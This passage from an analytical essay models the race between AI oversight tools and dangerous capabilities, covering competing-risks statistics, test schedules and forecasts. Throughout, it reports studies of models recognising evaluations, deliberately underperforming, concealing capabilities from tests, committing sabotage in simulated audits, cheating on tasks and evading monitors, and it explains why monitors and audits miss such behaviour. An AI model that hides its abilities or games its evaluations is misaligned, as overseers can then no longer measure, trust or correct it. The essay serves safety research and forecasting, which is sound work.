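With the lognormal timelines from the running example, the capability has a 50% chance of arriving by year 4 and the detector a 31% chance. If about 65% of the races on record were decided by then, both events would have arrived in 16% of all races, about as often as if the two dates were independent. If only 55% were decided, both would have arrived in 26%, and the two dates would be closely linked. A share below 50% or above 81% would mean that the timelines are wrong, since no copula allows it.

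Schwarz and colleagues proved that this information identifies the copula within many common families. It doesn't identify the copula among all symmetric copulas, because two of them can agree everywhere the record covers and differ elsewhere.

When one timeline is known, the result assumes a narrower set of families and also that the winner of a race doesn't depend on how long the race took. This second assumption can be tested. In the record of 100 races, oversight won 60%, 63% and 57% of the races decided in the three years, which gives no reason to reject it. The assumption could easily fail in real AI races if AI sped up one kind of research more each year.

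Lo and Wilke need even less. They assume only that one timeline has a known shape, such as a constant hazard. For each possible strength of dependence, they calculate the timeline implied by the record, then keep the strength that gives the assumed shape. Bedford and Meilijson's constant hazard left a range of possible medians, and adding a family of copulas reduces that range to a single value. But the method treats any departure from the assumed shape as a sign of dependence. If the detector's hazard was rising because AI was speeding up the research, the method would give the wrong dependence and timeline.

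Sometimes a single shock brings on both events at once, producing a tie. Gueye, Helali and Wade (2026), in *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring*, studied a model in which the dependence between the events comes entirely from such shocks, and found that what can be estimated depends heavily on how the observer records ties. Suppose that half of all races are decided by year three, that hazards are constant, and that oversight has 60% of the wins because the observer credits every tie to it. The median time to the dangerous capability could then be anything from 3 to 7.5 years. If the observer had also recorded that a third of oversight's wins were ties, the median would be exactly 5 years.

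Recording ties separately takes little effort and could be informative. In AI, however, a tie may only mean that the developer ran both tests on the same new model. The events could have happened months apart, and the method would wrongly attribute the tie to a shock when the testing schedule produced it.

### When the crew can see the failure coming

Engineers face a similar problem when a crew may replace a machine part before it fails, because the record shows only whichever event happened first. Good crews replace parts that look worn, so the failure and replacement dates are dependent, sometimes extremely so. Suppose a part has a constant hazard of failure and a median life of 4 years, and the crew replaces 90% of parts just before they would fail. Only a tenth of the failures then appear in the record. An analyst who assumed independence would estimate the hazard at a tenth of its true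 value and the median life at 40 years.

Lindqvist points out that independence implies that removing maintenance wouldn't change the rate of failures. Assuming independence could also mislead people about AI. If a developer quietly stopped nine out of ten models that were about to become dangerous, outsiders who assumed independence would think the danger was decades away.

Roger Cooke proposed a better assumption for this case, called *random signs*. A part gives some sign before it fails, and the chance that the crew notices doesn't depend on when the part would have failed. The failures the crew misses are then a random sample of all the failures that would have happened without maintenance. In the example, their median time is 4 years, which is correct. With this assumption, we can recover the timeline for failure without specifying a copula, but generally not the timeline for maintenance.

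Lindqvist describes assumptions of this kind as untestable from first events alone, but data can sometimes rule out random signs. This assumption says that the parts the crew replaces would have lasted as long as the parts it misses. Because the crew replaces parts before they would have failed, replacements should then tend to happen earlier than failures. If the record shows that they tend to happen later, the assumption is ruled out.

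In the AI case, the dangerous capability is the failure, and the maintenance is whatever the developer does in response to a warning, such as holding the model back until a detector works. Random signs would require the developer to be equally likely to catch a capability that would arrive next year and one that would arrive in ten years.

I doubt that AI developers would satisfy the random signs assumption. Fast progress leaves less time between the warning and the event, so developers would probably miss more of the early arrivals. If they catch 30% of the capabilities that would arrive before the median of 4 years, and 70% of the later ones, then 70% of the capabilities they miss are early ones. An analyst who assumed random signs would then estimate a 70% chance of arrival by year 4, when the true chance is 50%. Better monitoring in later years would push the error in the same direction.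 But later models may also be better at hiding the signs. If developers catch 70% of the early arrivals and 30% of the later ones, the same analyst would estimate 30%.

The most important difference from a worn bearing may be that an AI model can hide the warning signs. The invented capability event is hidden sabotage, so the models closest to it are also the most likely to suppress the warning. The random signs assumption seems more reasonable for a capability that a model has no reason to hide and that developers test for on a fixed schedule.

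### One history

All these methods use data from many races, but the race between AI oversight and dangerous capabilities will happen only once. Engineers sometimes have only one machine, but they can repair it and record each breakdown. *The Identifiability Problem for Repairable Systems Subject to Competing Risks* (Bedford and Lindqvist, 2004) examines when one long history of breakdowns is enough for estimation, using a machine with two parts that stops whenever either part fails.

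If the crew renews the whole machine after every breakdown, the history is a list of independent first arrivals, and Tsiatis's problem remains however long the list gets. If the crew replaces only the part that failed, the history identifies the model. The surviving part keeps ageing next to a new one, so the observer eventually sees the parts at every combination of ages, including those off the diagonal in the landscape picture of Tsiatis's theorem.

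With *minimal* repair, the crew patches the failed part just enough to restart the machine, leaving the part as worn as before. We then can't use one machine's history to estimate dependence, or even how each failure rate changes with age, because every age occurs only once.

AI development looks most like minimal repair. When a new model defeats a detector, researchers patch the detector and continue from there, rather than returning to the models and methods of three years ago and running that period again. It also somewhat resembles replacing one part, since a team can build an entirely new detector while capabilities keep advancing. But the theorem also needs the same failure rates to hold throughout a very long history, and AI development has been too unstable and too brief to meet that condition.

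### Could many small races stand in for the large one?

Forecasters could also split the one race into many smaller ones, one for each combination of developer, safeguard and dangerous capability. Together these would form a *reference class*, a set of past cases treated as comparable to the one being forecast. Five developers, six safeguards and four capabilities would give 120 races. The four cases below, from documents that the developers and their researchers produced in 2026, show what the entries might look like.

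| Developer and safeguard | Dangerous capability | Dates on record | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated search for jailbreaks that matches its bug bounty | None defined | Safeguard met its goal on October 6 | No race to score |
| Anthropic: tool that puts a model's internal activity into words | Recognising a test without writing so | Seen in the audit before Claude Opus 4.6's release; first arrival unknown | Probably the capability |
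| OpenAI: more secure environments for work on Astra | Critical hacking ability | Safeguard began on August 7; capability only suspected | Unknown |
| OpenAI: safeguards that flag bad behaviour by coding agents | Weakening those safeguards | Incident report dated October 20 | Depends on whether a safeguard that failed had "arrived" |

None of the four rows has a date for both events. Companies usually write these documents to report a milestone or an incident, so they have little reason to date the other event. The missing dates would help more than most of the assumptions above. In small races the first event rarely prevents the second, so an observer who kept watching could record both. With about 20 independent pairs of dates, dependence as strong as in the chips example (a Kendall's τ of one third) would typically be detectable at two standard errors. Detecting it by counting open races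 in four groups would take about 51,000 races.

Selection is the most obvious problem with such a record. Suppose oversight wins 30 small races and loses 20, and developers publish every win but only half of the losses. The public record then shows 30 wins and 10 losses, so a true win rate of 60% looks like 75%. News coverage could instead make the rate look too low, since safeguards that work without incident are rarely reported. Analysts also introduce selection when they decide after the event which safeguard was racing against which capability.

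The races also share causes. The same model may enter dozens of them, and the same interpretability team may build several of the safeguards. If the outcomes of any two races have a correlation of 0.3, then 40 races carry as much information about the underlying rate as

40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) ≈ 3 independent races.

An estimate of 60% would have a standard error of about 28 percentage points. Adding races of the same kind hardly helps, because even a thousand of them would provide only as much information as 3.3 independent races. The shared causes are less of a problem if they will also affect the large race, since the small races are then evidence about the conditions it will face. But the large race will probably involve later models, and perhaps different teams and laws.

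Differences in stakes are harder to correct for. A developer may try much harder to prevent a catastrophe than a jailbreak, which would make forecasts based on the small races too pessimistic. But a model able to cause a catastrophe may be much better at defeating safeguards, which would make those forecasts too optimistic. An analyst could grade the small races by severity and look for a trend, but would have to extrapolate it beyond the most severe case on record. The record also has no races whose loss would have stopped people from keeping records, so it includes only losses that developers survived.

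## Would anyone know when either event had happened?

Most of the small races on record lack a date for at least one event, and better record-keeping would only partly fix that. Even a developer with complete records would know only when a test found a capability, which may have been present for months. The recorded date for a working detector can instead be too early, because its makers can announce a success that later tests contradict.

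### Three and a half months late

Suppose a developer runs the invented sabotage exercise every three months, and each round has a 60% chance of revealing the capability if the model has it. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at any point between two rounds, the next round is 1.5 months away on average. The developer needs an average of 1/0.6, or 1.67, rounds to catch it, and the extra 0.67 of a round adds 2 months. The average delay is therefore 3.5 months, and after two rounds there is still a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that nobody has noticed the capability.

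The usual analysis of *interval-censored* dates like this one takes the last clean test as the earliest possible date and the first positive test as the latest. This fails if tests can miss the capability. Suppose the developer gets its first positive result after a long run of clean ones, and the capability was equally likely to arrive in any quarter. There is then a 60% chance that it arrived after the last clean test, a 24% chance that it arrived in the quarter before that test, and a 16% chance that it arrived earlier still, so the usual analysis would exclude the true date 40% of the time.

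In one example, the capability arrives two months before a detector passes its public test, and everyone learns of the test result that day. To record the order correctly, the observer needs a round of the exercise to fall within those two months (a two-in-three chance) and to catch the capability (a 60% chance). Both happen 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the observer wrongly records that oversight came first. The error rate drops to 16% if the capability arrives six months before the detector, and to about 3% if it arrives a year before.

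The size of this error depends on how many races are close. In the running example, with constant hazards and independent times, oversight comes first 40% of the time, but an observer who relied on the quarterly exercise would record 42%. The error is small because the arrival times are spread over so many years that a few months rarely change the order. The small races that might serve as a reference class are more prone to this error. If everything happened ten times as fast, with medians of 4.8 months for the capability and 7.2 months for the detector, the true figure would still be 40%, but the same quarterly exercise would record 55%.

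Developers know that a model could reach a dangerous level of capability between tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities, allows for this by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels. Google may also test more often if progress is using up that margin. But it does the full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, and repeats it for a later version only if it thinks that version's gains could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Testing therefore follows the release schedule, with lighter checks on some versions in between.

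### Misses that repeat

The arithmetic so far assumes that each round has an independent chance of catching what earlier rounds missed. That is reasonable if misses are due to chance, but not if the model recognises the test and holds back, since a model that does this in March will presumably do it again in June.

A catch rate of 60% could mean that each round has a 60% chance of catching any given capable model, or that every round catches the same 60% of capable models and never catches the other 40%. One round isn't enough to distinguish these cases, which have very different effects on the record. The figures below give the chance that an observer records oversight as arriving first when the true chance that it does is 40%. They assume that nobody discovers the capability in some other way, such as through an accident.

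| How the exercise misses | Quarterly rounds | Daily rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, 40% of the time in each round | 42% | 40% |
| Always, for 40% of capable models | 65% | 64% |

Daily testing removes the first error but barely reduces the second. A different kind of test might reduce the second more, if it doesn't have the same weakness.

Clean results are also weaker evidence when misses repeat. Someone who starts with even odds that a model has the capability should lower that to 29% after one clean round. If misses happen by chance, a second clean round lowers the estimate to 14%. If a test that misses the capability once will miss it every time, the estimate stays at 29% however many rounds the developer runs.

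The bias can also grow over time. If 20 dangerous capabilities arrive in each of three years, but models get better at hiding them, tests might catch 60% in the first year, 30% in the second and 15% in the third. The recorded count would then fall from 12 to 6 to 3, and people would conclude that dangerous capabilities were becoming rarer.

A statistician can correct for missed detections if they know what fraction of models with the capability the tests catch. A developer could estimate that fraction by deliberately building models that have the capability and counting how many the tests catch. But these models conceal it only as well as their builders trained them to, and a future model that learned concealment on its own may do it much better, so the estimate could be too high.

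### Good news comes early

The invented detector arrives when it first catches 95% of the planted lies, so a single lucky score would count as its arrival. If the test contains 200 lies and the detector on average catches 92% of lies of that kind, it has about a 7% chance of reaching 95% on this test by luck. A team that enters ten equally good versions, whose mistakes are unrelated, has about an even chance that at least one passes. Because the test is public and fixed, the team can also tune the detector to it, deliberately or not.

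Luck can also cause the capability to be recorded too early, since a model that succeeds in 45% of runs may happen to succeed in half. But a developer with an alarming result has much more reason to repeat the test than a team with a long-awaited pass. So both errors make the situation look safer than it is, because the dangerous capability is recorded late and the oversight tool early. If detector teams announced success three months too soon, on top of the chance misses in quarterly testing, the recorded figure in the running example would rise from 42% to 44%.

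Outside checks would catch some premature announcements, but such checks seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a safety claim needs evidence that something is absent, which is harder to produce than evidence that a model can do something. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and had only one coder, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations properly.

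Some thresholds, however, can be reached before a model has the dangerous capability. Google tracks a level called stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to find out and use relevant facts about the setting in which it is running. A model reaches the level when, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This threshold is cautious and fairly easy to date, but the date marks when evaluators no longer had enough evidence to rule out the danger. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the quality of the tests as well as the abilities of the models.

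### What developers measure about deception

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. None of the frontier models they tested showed worrying levels of either. They reasoned that a model that fails such tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully, so a developer could use the failures to argue that the model is safe.

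That argument needs models to try their best, and developers were already unsure whether they did. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied partly on Claude Opus 4 being weak at deception on complex tasks, but said the company lacked "high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities", meaning its success in getting the model to show the most it can do. In October 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a passage from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 in which Anthropic declined to publish the full results of one set of tests because the model had often written that it thought the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in real situations.

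Models now commonly recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), published in September, tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, with material from 13 other benchmarks. The models had AUROC scores above 0.75, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, they would rank the pair correctly more than three times in four. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. On an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 where models worked as agents.

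Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested gives much lower figures. *EvalDetectBench* reports that models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention it less than 1% of the time, though they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests and did significant reasoning about how it would be graded, and that these didn't always appear in what it wrote.

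A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which studies how models behave when tested in Indian languages, cites some reassuring results from earlier work in English. One team compared how often models complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they did not. Only 5 of 25 models showed a difference of more than one percentage point. Another team found that a model's written remarks about being in a test had little effect on what it did.

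Google DeepMind's audits support the same conclusion. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an automated system that puts Gemini models to work in simulated companies and codebases and looks for sabotage. According to a summary by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the models committed sabotage in about 2–3% of runs, and the rate fell to fractions of a percent when the scenarios were made more natural. A model that behaved well only when it spotted a test should misbehave more as the scenarios become more natural. The drop therefore suggests that these models weren't hiding much misbehavior, although the original scenarios also contained deliberate temptations, which may explain part of the drop.

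So the wording of the capability event matters a good deal. If the event is a model telling tests from real use better than chance, it has already happened, though nobody can say exactly when. If the event is a model using that skill to conceal a dangerous ability, there is little evidence of it so far, but successful concealment would be hard to detect.

Changes in official risk levels don't show when the event happened either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, reported no new concerning alignment properties and repeated the company's view that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm at low instead of very low, explaining that recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The disclosures changed the company's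 estimate, so the date of the new rating doesn't show when models became riskier.

Google's reported concerns broadened similarly. In November 2025, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. By October 2026, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. If a model can deliberately underperform, every estimate of when a capability emerged is less reliable, even for capabilities unrelated to deception.

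Benchmarks also rarely test for some kinds of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test whether models make false statements, but only 18% test whether models mislead by leaving something out, and just three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Most of the 50 concern errors that arise as side effects of training, such as fabricated citations, and benchmarks for deception in pursuit of a goal are still at an early stage. The invented detector has to catch 95% of planted lies, so it too could pass while missing a model that never says anything false but fails to mention the sabotage.

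### How good is the oversight?

Researchers can detect some information inside models that doesn't appear in what the models write. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of six models. In each model, the probe at the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

A score of 0.7 is real evidence of an internal difference, but it would make a poor detector. If the probe's readings for the two kinds of prompt follow bell curves with equal spread, then allowing 1% false alarms would let it catch only about 6% of the cases. Catching 95% with 1% false alarms, as the invented detector must do, takes an AUROC of about 0.9975. (The probes separate kinds of prompt, and a lie detector has a different job, so this only shows how demanding such a standard is.)

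A good score on a fixed test can also overstate how much a developer has improved a model's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes attempts at Anthropic to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models, measured with a set of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. So alignment training can carry over to new situations, but someone who saw only the test scores might not know which kind of training had produced them. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

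As audits improve, models that were audited earlier tend to look worse. In its system cards, Anthropic scores several old and new models for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, using an automated auditing tool called Petri. For newer cards, it uses newer versions of the tool and a different model as judge. EleutherAI compared the cards and found that the same model's score tended to get worse from one card to the next. Since the model hadn't changed, the difference must come from the audit.

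Within any single card, however, newer models score better than older ones. EleutherAI estimated from five cards, Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, that measured misbehaviour halves about every four months. Together, the two trends suggest that Anthropic quickly fixes the problems its audits can find and that the next audit finds more. They also mean that a trend line through the scores from each model's own release card would be misleading, because each card measures misbehaviour differently.

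The evidence has some weak points. EleutherAI read the scores off bar charts, so they are accurate only to within 0.1 or 0.2 of a point. A harsher judge would raise an old model's score even if it found nothing new. Newer audits may also test old models in situations that never arose while those models were in use.

EleutherAI estimated that an audit catches between 30% and 90% of misbehaviour at the time it happens, with 50% as a central guess. The estimate draws on experiments in which monitors watched AI agents hide a side task, and on cybersecurity, where organisations have for a decade noticed only about 43% of intrusions themselves. Neither is very close to auditing a frontier model, so the wide range probably reflects what is known better than the central guess does.

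Re-auditing a model with better methods could help estimate how much misbehaviour the first audit missed. Suppose the first audit finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of the model's tasks, and later, better audits find 3.8%, then 4.7%, 4.9% and 5.0%. If the figure is levelling off at 5%, the first audit caught about half. This estimate would come years after it was needed, but it would replace forecasters' current guess at the catch rate with a measurement. It could still be wrong, because the figure would also level off if auditing methods had stopped improving or if they all missed the same misbehaviour.

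EleutherAI therefore wants developers to keep old models, old audits and a representative sample of the work the models did, so that people can run new audits on old models and old audits on new ones. Some of this is difficult because agents often search the web, which changes over time.

Saved models would also help date capabilities. If a developer had kept one version from each of the past twelve months, and a new test found the capability in the latest, the developer could test the version from the middle of the year, then the one from the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. Four tests would be enough to find the month the capability appeared, provided the test never misses it and the capability never disappears once it has arrived. This would fill gaps in a testing schedule, although a model that can conceal the capability from the new test would also conceal it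 in the saved versions.

Later corrections to the recorded dates would mostly count against oversight. Re-auditing can show that a capability arrived earlier than recorded, and that an oversight tool fell short of its standard when it officially passed. If the record showed oversight arriving only slightly before the capability, a correction a few years later could easily reverse the order.

### Forecasting from scores

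Recording only the date of an event discards most of the information in the test results. Suppose the best model on sale succeeds at the sabotage exercise in 10% of runs in the first quarter, then 15%, 22% and 31% in the next three. The event requires 50%, so a record of dates would show only "not yet" for all four quarters. But on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is suited to percentages, the scores rise steadily by about 0.47 per quarter, and at that pace they'll reach 50% in about five months.

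Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did something similar for AI capabilities in general. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% and α says how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they could place all the models on a single scale, even if two models had never taken the same test. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

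If a dangerous capability needed a model 1.1 units above today's best, it would be 2 years away on that trend, or between 1.6 and 2.4 years across the interval. If progress everywhere sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR measured at Anthropic, it would be about one year away. But these estimates depend on knowing that the capability needs 1.1 units rather than 0.5 or 2, which can't be learned from the scale. The same researchers admit that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability would predict, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Skill at deception could also be higher or lower than overall capability would predict.

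Some scores are closer to the danger. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the figure was 8.0%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. A forecaster could follow this figure for years without waiting for any event. But it measures how often models cheat, and a model that rarely cheats may still be able to do it very well.

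Researchers can test whether gradual scores give real warning of a sudden ability, at least in small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (July 2026), Howe trained 30 small language models that were identical except for their random starting points. The study looked at induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in a text. Induction appeared fairly suddenly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. Before it appeared, a simpler component formed inside each model, which looks back at the previous token (a word or piece of a word).

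The 30 models formed this component in almost exactly the same order as they later gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Its formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training. The best possible rule based on the model's overall prediction error ordered the models just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps. Howe calls this a nowcast, because the change is already under way by then.

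The models' *behaviour* also began to improve gradually before the sudden change, but unlike the signal inside the model, this early improvement was unrelated to when the change would come (the rank correlation was −0.03). This is the most important result for AI oversight, because it means that a steadily rising score on an exercise is not enough by itself to forecast a threshold crossing. The five-month forecast above could therefore be unfounded.

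To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could never develop the ability, either because their training data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then tried to break the rule with an artificial language in which the early component was useful for its own sake. The component formed in all 10 models that couldn't develop the ability, so all 10 gave false alarms. The behaviour score was useless alone, but requiring an early improvement in it as well as the component eliminated these false alarms and lengthened the median warning to 1,900 steps.

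The 975-step delay also did not hold when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the delay 2.3 times as long. The signal's relative timing was more consistent. Across 80 runs, it typically appeared 84% of the way to the step at which the model gained the ability, so a model whose signal appeared at step 10,000 would be expected to gain the ability around step 11,900. Howe set a range for this prediction in advance, which in this example would be steps 11,100 to 13,600. In a final test, all five new models fell within the equivalent range.

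The study is careful, but it covers one harmless ability in models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Larger public models, of up to about a billion parameters, also formed the component before the ability, but they couldn't be used to test whether the component's timing predicts anything from one run to the next. For hidden sabotage, nobody knows what the early component would be, or whether there is one. Companies also train each frontier model only once, so they have no otherwise identical models without the capability on which to measure false alarms. In earlier experiments on other tasks, Howe found that monitors tuned to avoid false alarms missed what they were meant to detect when the training method changed, and AI companies change their methods frequently.

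The warning would also be short. Howe's forecasts cover a single training run, while the race between oversight and dangerous capabilities spans many generations of models. In a three-month run, 15% of training is about two weeks, which is long enough to stop the run or lock the model down but too short to build a working lie detector.

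## What do existing forecasts and models of the race say?

Some forecasters have already summarised the race between safety and capabilities in a single number, and others have modelled how it might unfold. None of them had records of past races, so their results depend heavily on how they define the two sides and what they assume about the links between them.

### A 1% chance of solving the control problem first

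Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions. In April 2022, its users gave a 10% chance that researchers would solve the control problem before the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written for a contest on the site. The control problem includes giving AI the right goals and limiting what it can do if its goals are wrong. By about October 2024, the chance of solving it before "weak" AGI was 1%. That figure appeared beside a different question, Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*, and the wording of the control problem question may have changed since 2022.

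Most of the drop could come from forecasters expecting AGI sooner, rather than from less confidence in safety research. In 2022 the crowd's median date for AGI was 2037, about 15 years away. By October 2024 its median for weak AGI was April 2028, only 3.5 years away. If AGI arrives exactly on those dates and researchers have the same small chance of solving the control problem each year, a 10% chance over 15 years becomes 2.4% over 3.5 years.

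The rules also make a "No" more likely. The 2022 question resolves as No if researchers solve the control problem after AGI but before superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every task. The essay treated this as minor because the crowd's median forecast for the gap between the two was then under six months. In mid-2026, Metaculus users' median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 28 months. With a gap that long, researchers could solve the problem two years before the first superintelligence and the question would still resolve as No.

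Weak AGI is an odd marker for the arrival of dangerous capabilities. It requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a particular Turing test and do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam after training on fewer than ten such exams. A system could be dangerous without meeting every requirement, and it could be able to meet them all without anyone running the tests.

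In mid-2026, the crowd gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Different people may have answered the two questions, and nobody gets credit for correctly predicting extinction. But if both numbers are roughly what the crowd believes, it expects humanity to lose this race and survive. "Solving the control problem" would then be a much higher standard than avoiding extinction requires.

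The other well-known question is about an event that is easier to date. In June 2026, 218 forecasters on Metaculus put a 1% chance on OpenAI announcing, by the end of June 2027, that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, the same figure as in September 2025. NMorrison (2023) posted the question on July 5, 2023, at the start of the four years that OpenAI had given its Superalignment team to solve those problems. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, so the forecast is now largely about whether the company will announce success on an old goal. It also doesn't measure the chance that the problems will be solved, because OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work and a rival could find a working one.

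A similar question on another site, *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, had a stricter judge in Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. It would resolve as No if the team dissolved before he believed it had succeeded, and it did resolve as No, well before the 2027 deadline. That outcome concerns one company's team and doesn't show when anyone will have adequate oversight.

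Forecasters give much higher figures for less demanding standards. Metaculus also asks what percentage of alignment experts, surveyed in 2029, will consider the techniques available then sufficient. The crowd's central estimate was 40.6% in September 2025 and 19.8% the following June. Only 35 people had answered by the first date and 37 by the second, so a few people changing their forecasts could explain the drop. These figures are shares of experts, not probabilities, but they are hard to reconcile with the 1% forecasts unless "sufficient" is a far easier standard than "solved".

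I think the 1% figures are decent evidence that forecasters don't expect anyone to achieve, or even declare, complete success soon. They help little in forecasting a narrower event, such as the hypothetical lie detector passing its test.

### Forecasts that contain the dependence

A direct forecast of which event comes first doesn't need a copula, because each forecaster has already allowed for whatever links between the events they have in mind, but nobody else can see or check those links. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) makes some of them explicit. In one unattributed set of answers, the risk is 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% in the following two decades and 15% in the rest of the century.

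Answers of this kind, combined with a timeline for the capability alone, are enough to give an overall probability. In the running example with lognormal times, the dangerous capability has about a 37% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a 56% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 7% chance of arriving later. Weighting the three risks by these chances gives

0.37 × 50% + 0.56 × 28% + 0.07 × 16% ≈ 35%.

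The method works for both existential risk and the chance that the dangerous capability comes first, though the two are different. It replaces one unknown copula with several conditional probabilities that people can at least argue about.

Separate forecasts for oversight tools can hide this dependence. A critic of the questions in the *ai risk microdynamics survey* objected that a test for misaligned AI would need interpretability tools far beyond those of the time. Research on such tools might also solve alignment, so the critic thought forecasters shouldn't treat the test and a solution to alignment as uncorrelated. The critic also expected the test to arrive within days of anyone deploying an aligned superintelligence. A forecast of the test's date alone would therefore combine cases where the test arrives in time to help with cases where an already safe AI supplies it.

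### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

EleutherAI's 2026 model, which David Johnston led, tracks what share of the AI labour used to build more AI is *uncooperative*, rather than modelling a race to a finishing line. Labour counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag its behaviour and it tends to pass that behaviour on to future systems. All other AI labour is *cooperative*.

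Let q_u and q_c be the uncooperative and cooperative shares, and let q_h be the amount of human labour divided by the amount of AI labour. The main equation is

q_u′ = γ (F_u / F − q_u),

where F is all new production of AI labour, F_u is the uncooperative part of it, and γ is how quickly new systems replace old ones. So the uncooperative share always moves toward its share of new production. That production is

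F_u = (1 − O_fix) × (k_c q_c + k_h q_h + k_u q_u).

The first two terms in the second bracket are *leakage*, meaning uncooperative behaviour that cooperative AI and humans produce by accident. The third is uncooperative labour producing more uncooperative labour. O_fix is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, and it reduces all three terms.

O_fix depends on a second contest. Developers have a stock b of problems they have documented but not fixed and a stock s of problems they have fixed. Against these stands a stock e of ways to fail that escape them altogether. Then

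O_fix = s / (b + s + e).

People and cooperative AI add to b, and fixes move problems from b to s at rate ρ. The stock e grows on its own as automation creates new kinds of work to monitor, and uncooperative AI adds to e by evading detection.

The prime in q_u′ means change per unit of ln A, where A is the amount of AI labour. The model therefore uses growth in AI labour instead of days to measure time, much as the earlier clock used research done, so a fast takeoff and a slow one go through the same sequence of shares.

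EleutherAI based its central estimates on a mixture of data and judgment.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour observed today | 2.5% | Google's simulated audits; OpenAI's monitoring of deception in real use |
| Fraction of misbehaviour that developers observe | 50% | Monitoring experiments and cybersecurity |
| True uncooperative share today | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
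| Leakage, from humans or AI | 6.2% | Chosen to reproduce today's level and trend |
| Fix rate ρ | 1.27 | AI labour doubles in about 5 months; audited misbehaviour halves in about 4 |
| Evasion's advantage over monitoring | 2 | Judgment, with no strong reason to rule out 10 |
| Self-reproduction relative to cooperative AI | 1 | Judgment |

With these values, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. At 25%, uncooperative labour reproduces itself and leakage adds about 4.7 percentage points, for a total of 29.7. Fixes intercept about 19% of this, leaving 24.1. Some of the intercepted labour is wasted instead of becoming cooperative, so total production falls to about 96. Since 24.1 is about 25% of 96, the share stops changing. At a share of 10%, the same calculation gives about 12%, so the share is still rising when it passes the 10% line that EleutherAI treats as high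 risk.

EleutherAI calls that line somewhat arbitrary. It built the model for a world where a large majority of AI is cooperative, and warns that the model is less informative above 10%. In reality, a large pool of uncooperative AI might fight back openly, or a frightened industry might move its resources to safety. The central result is therefore stronger evidence that the share crosses the line than that it stops at 25%.

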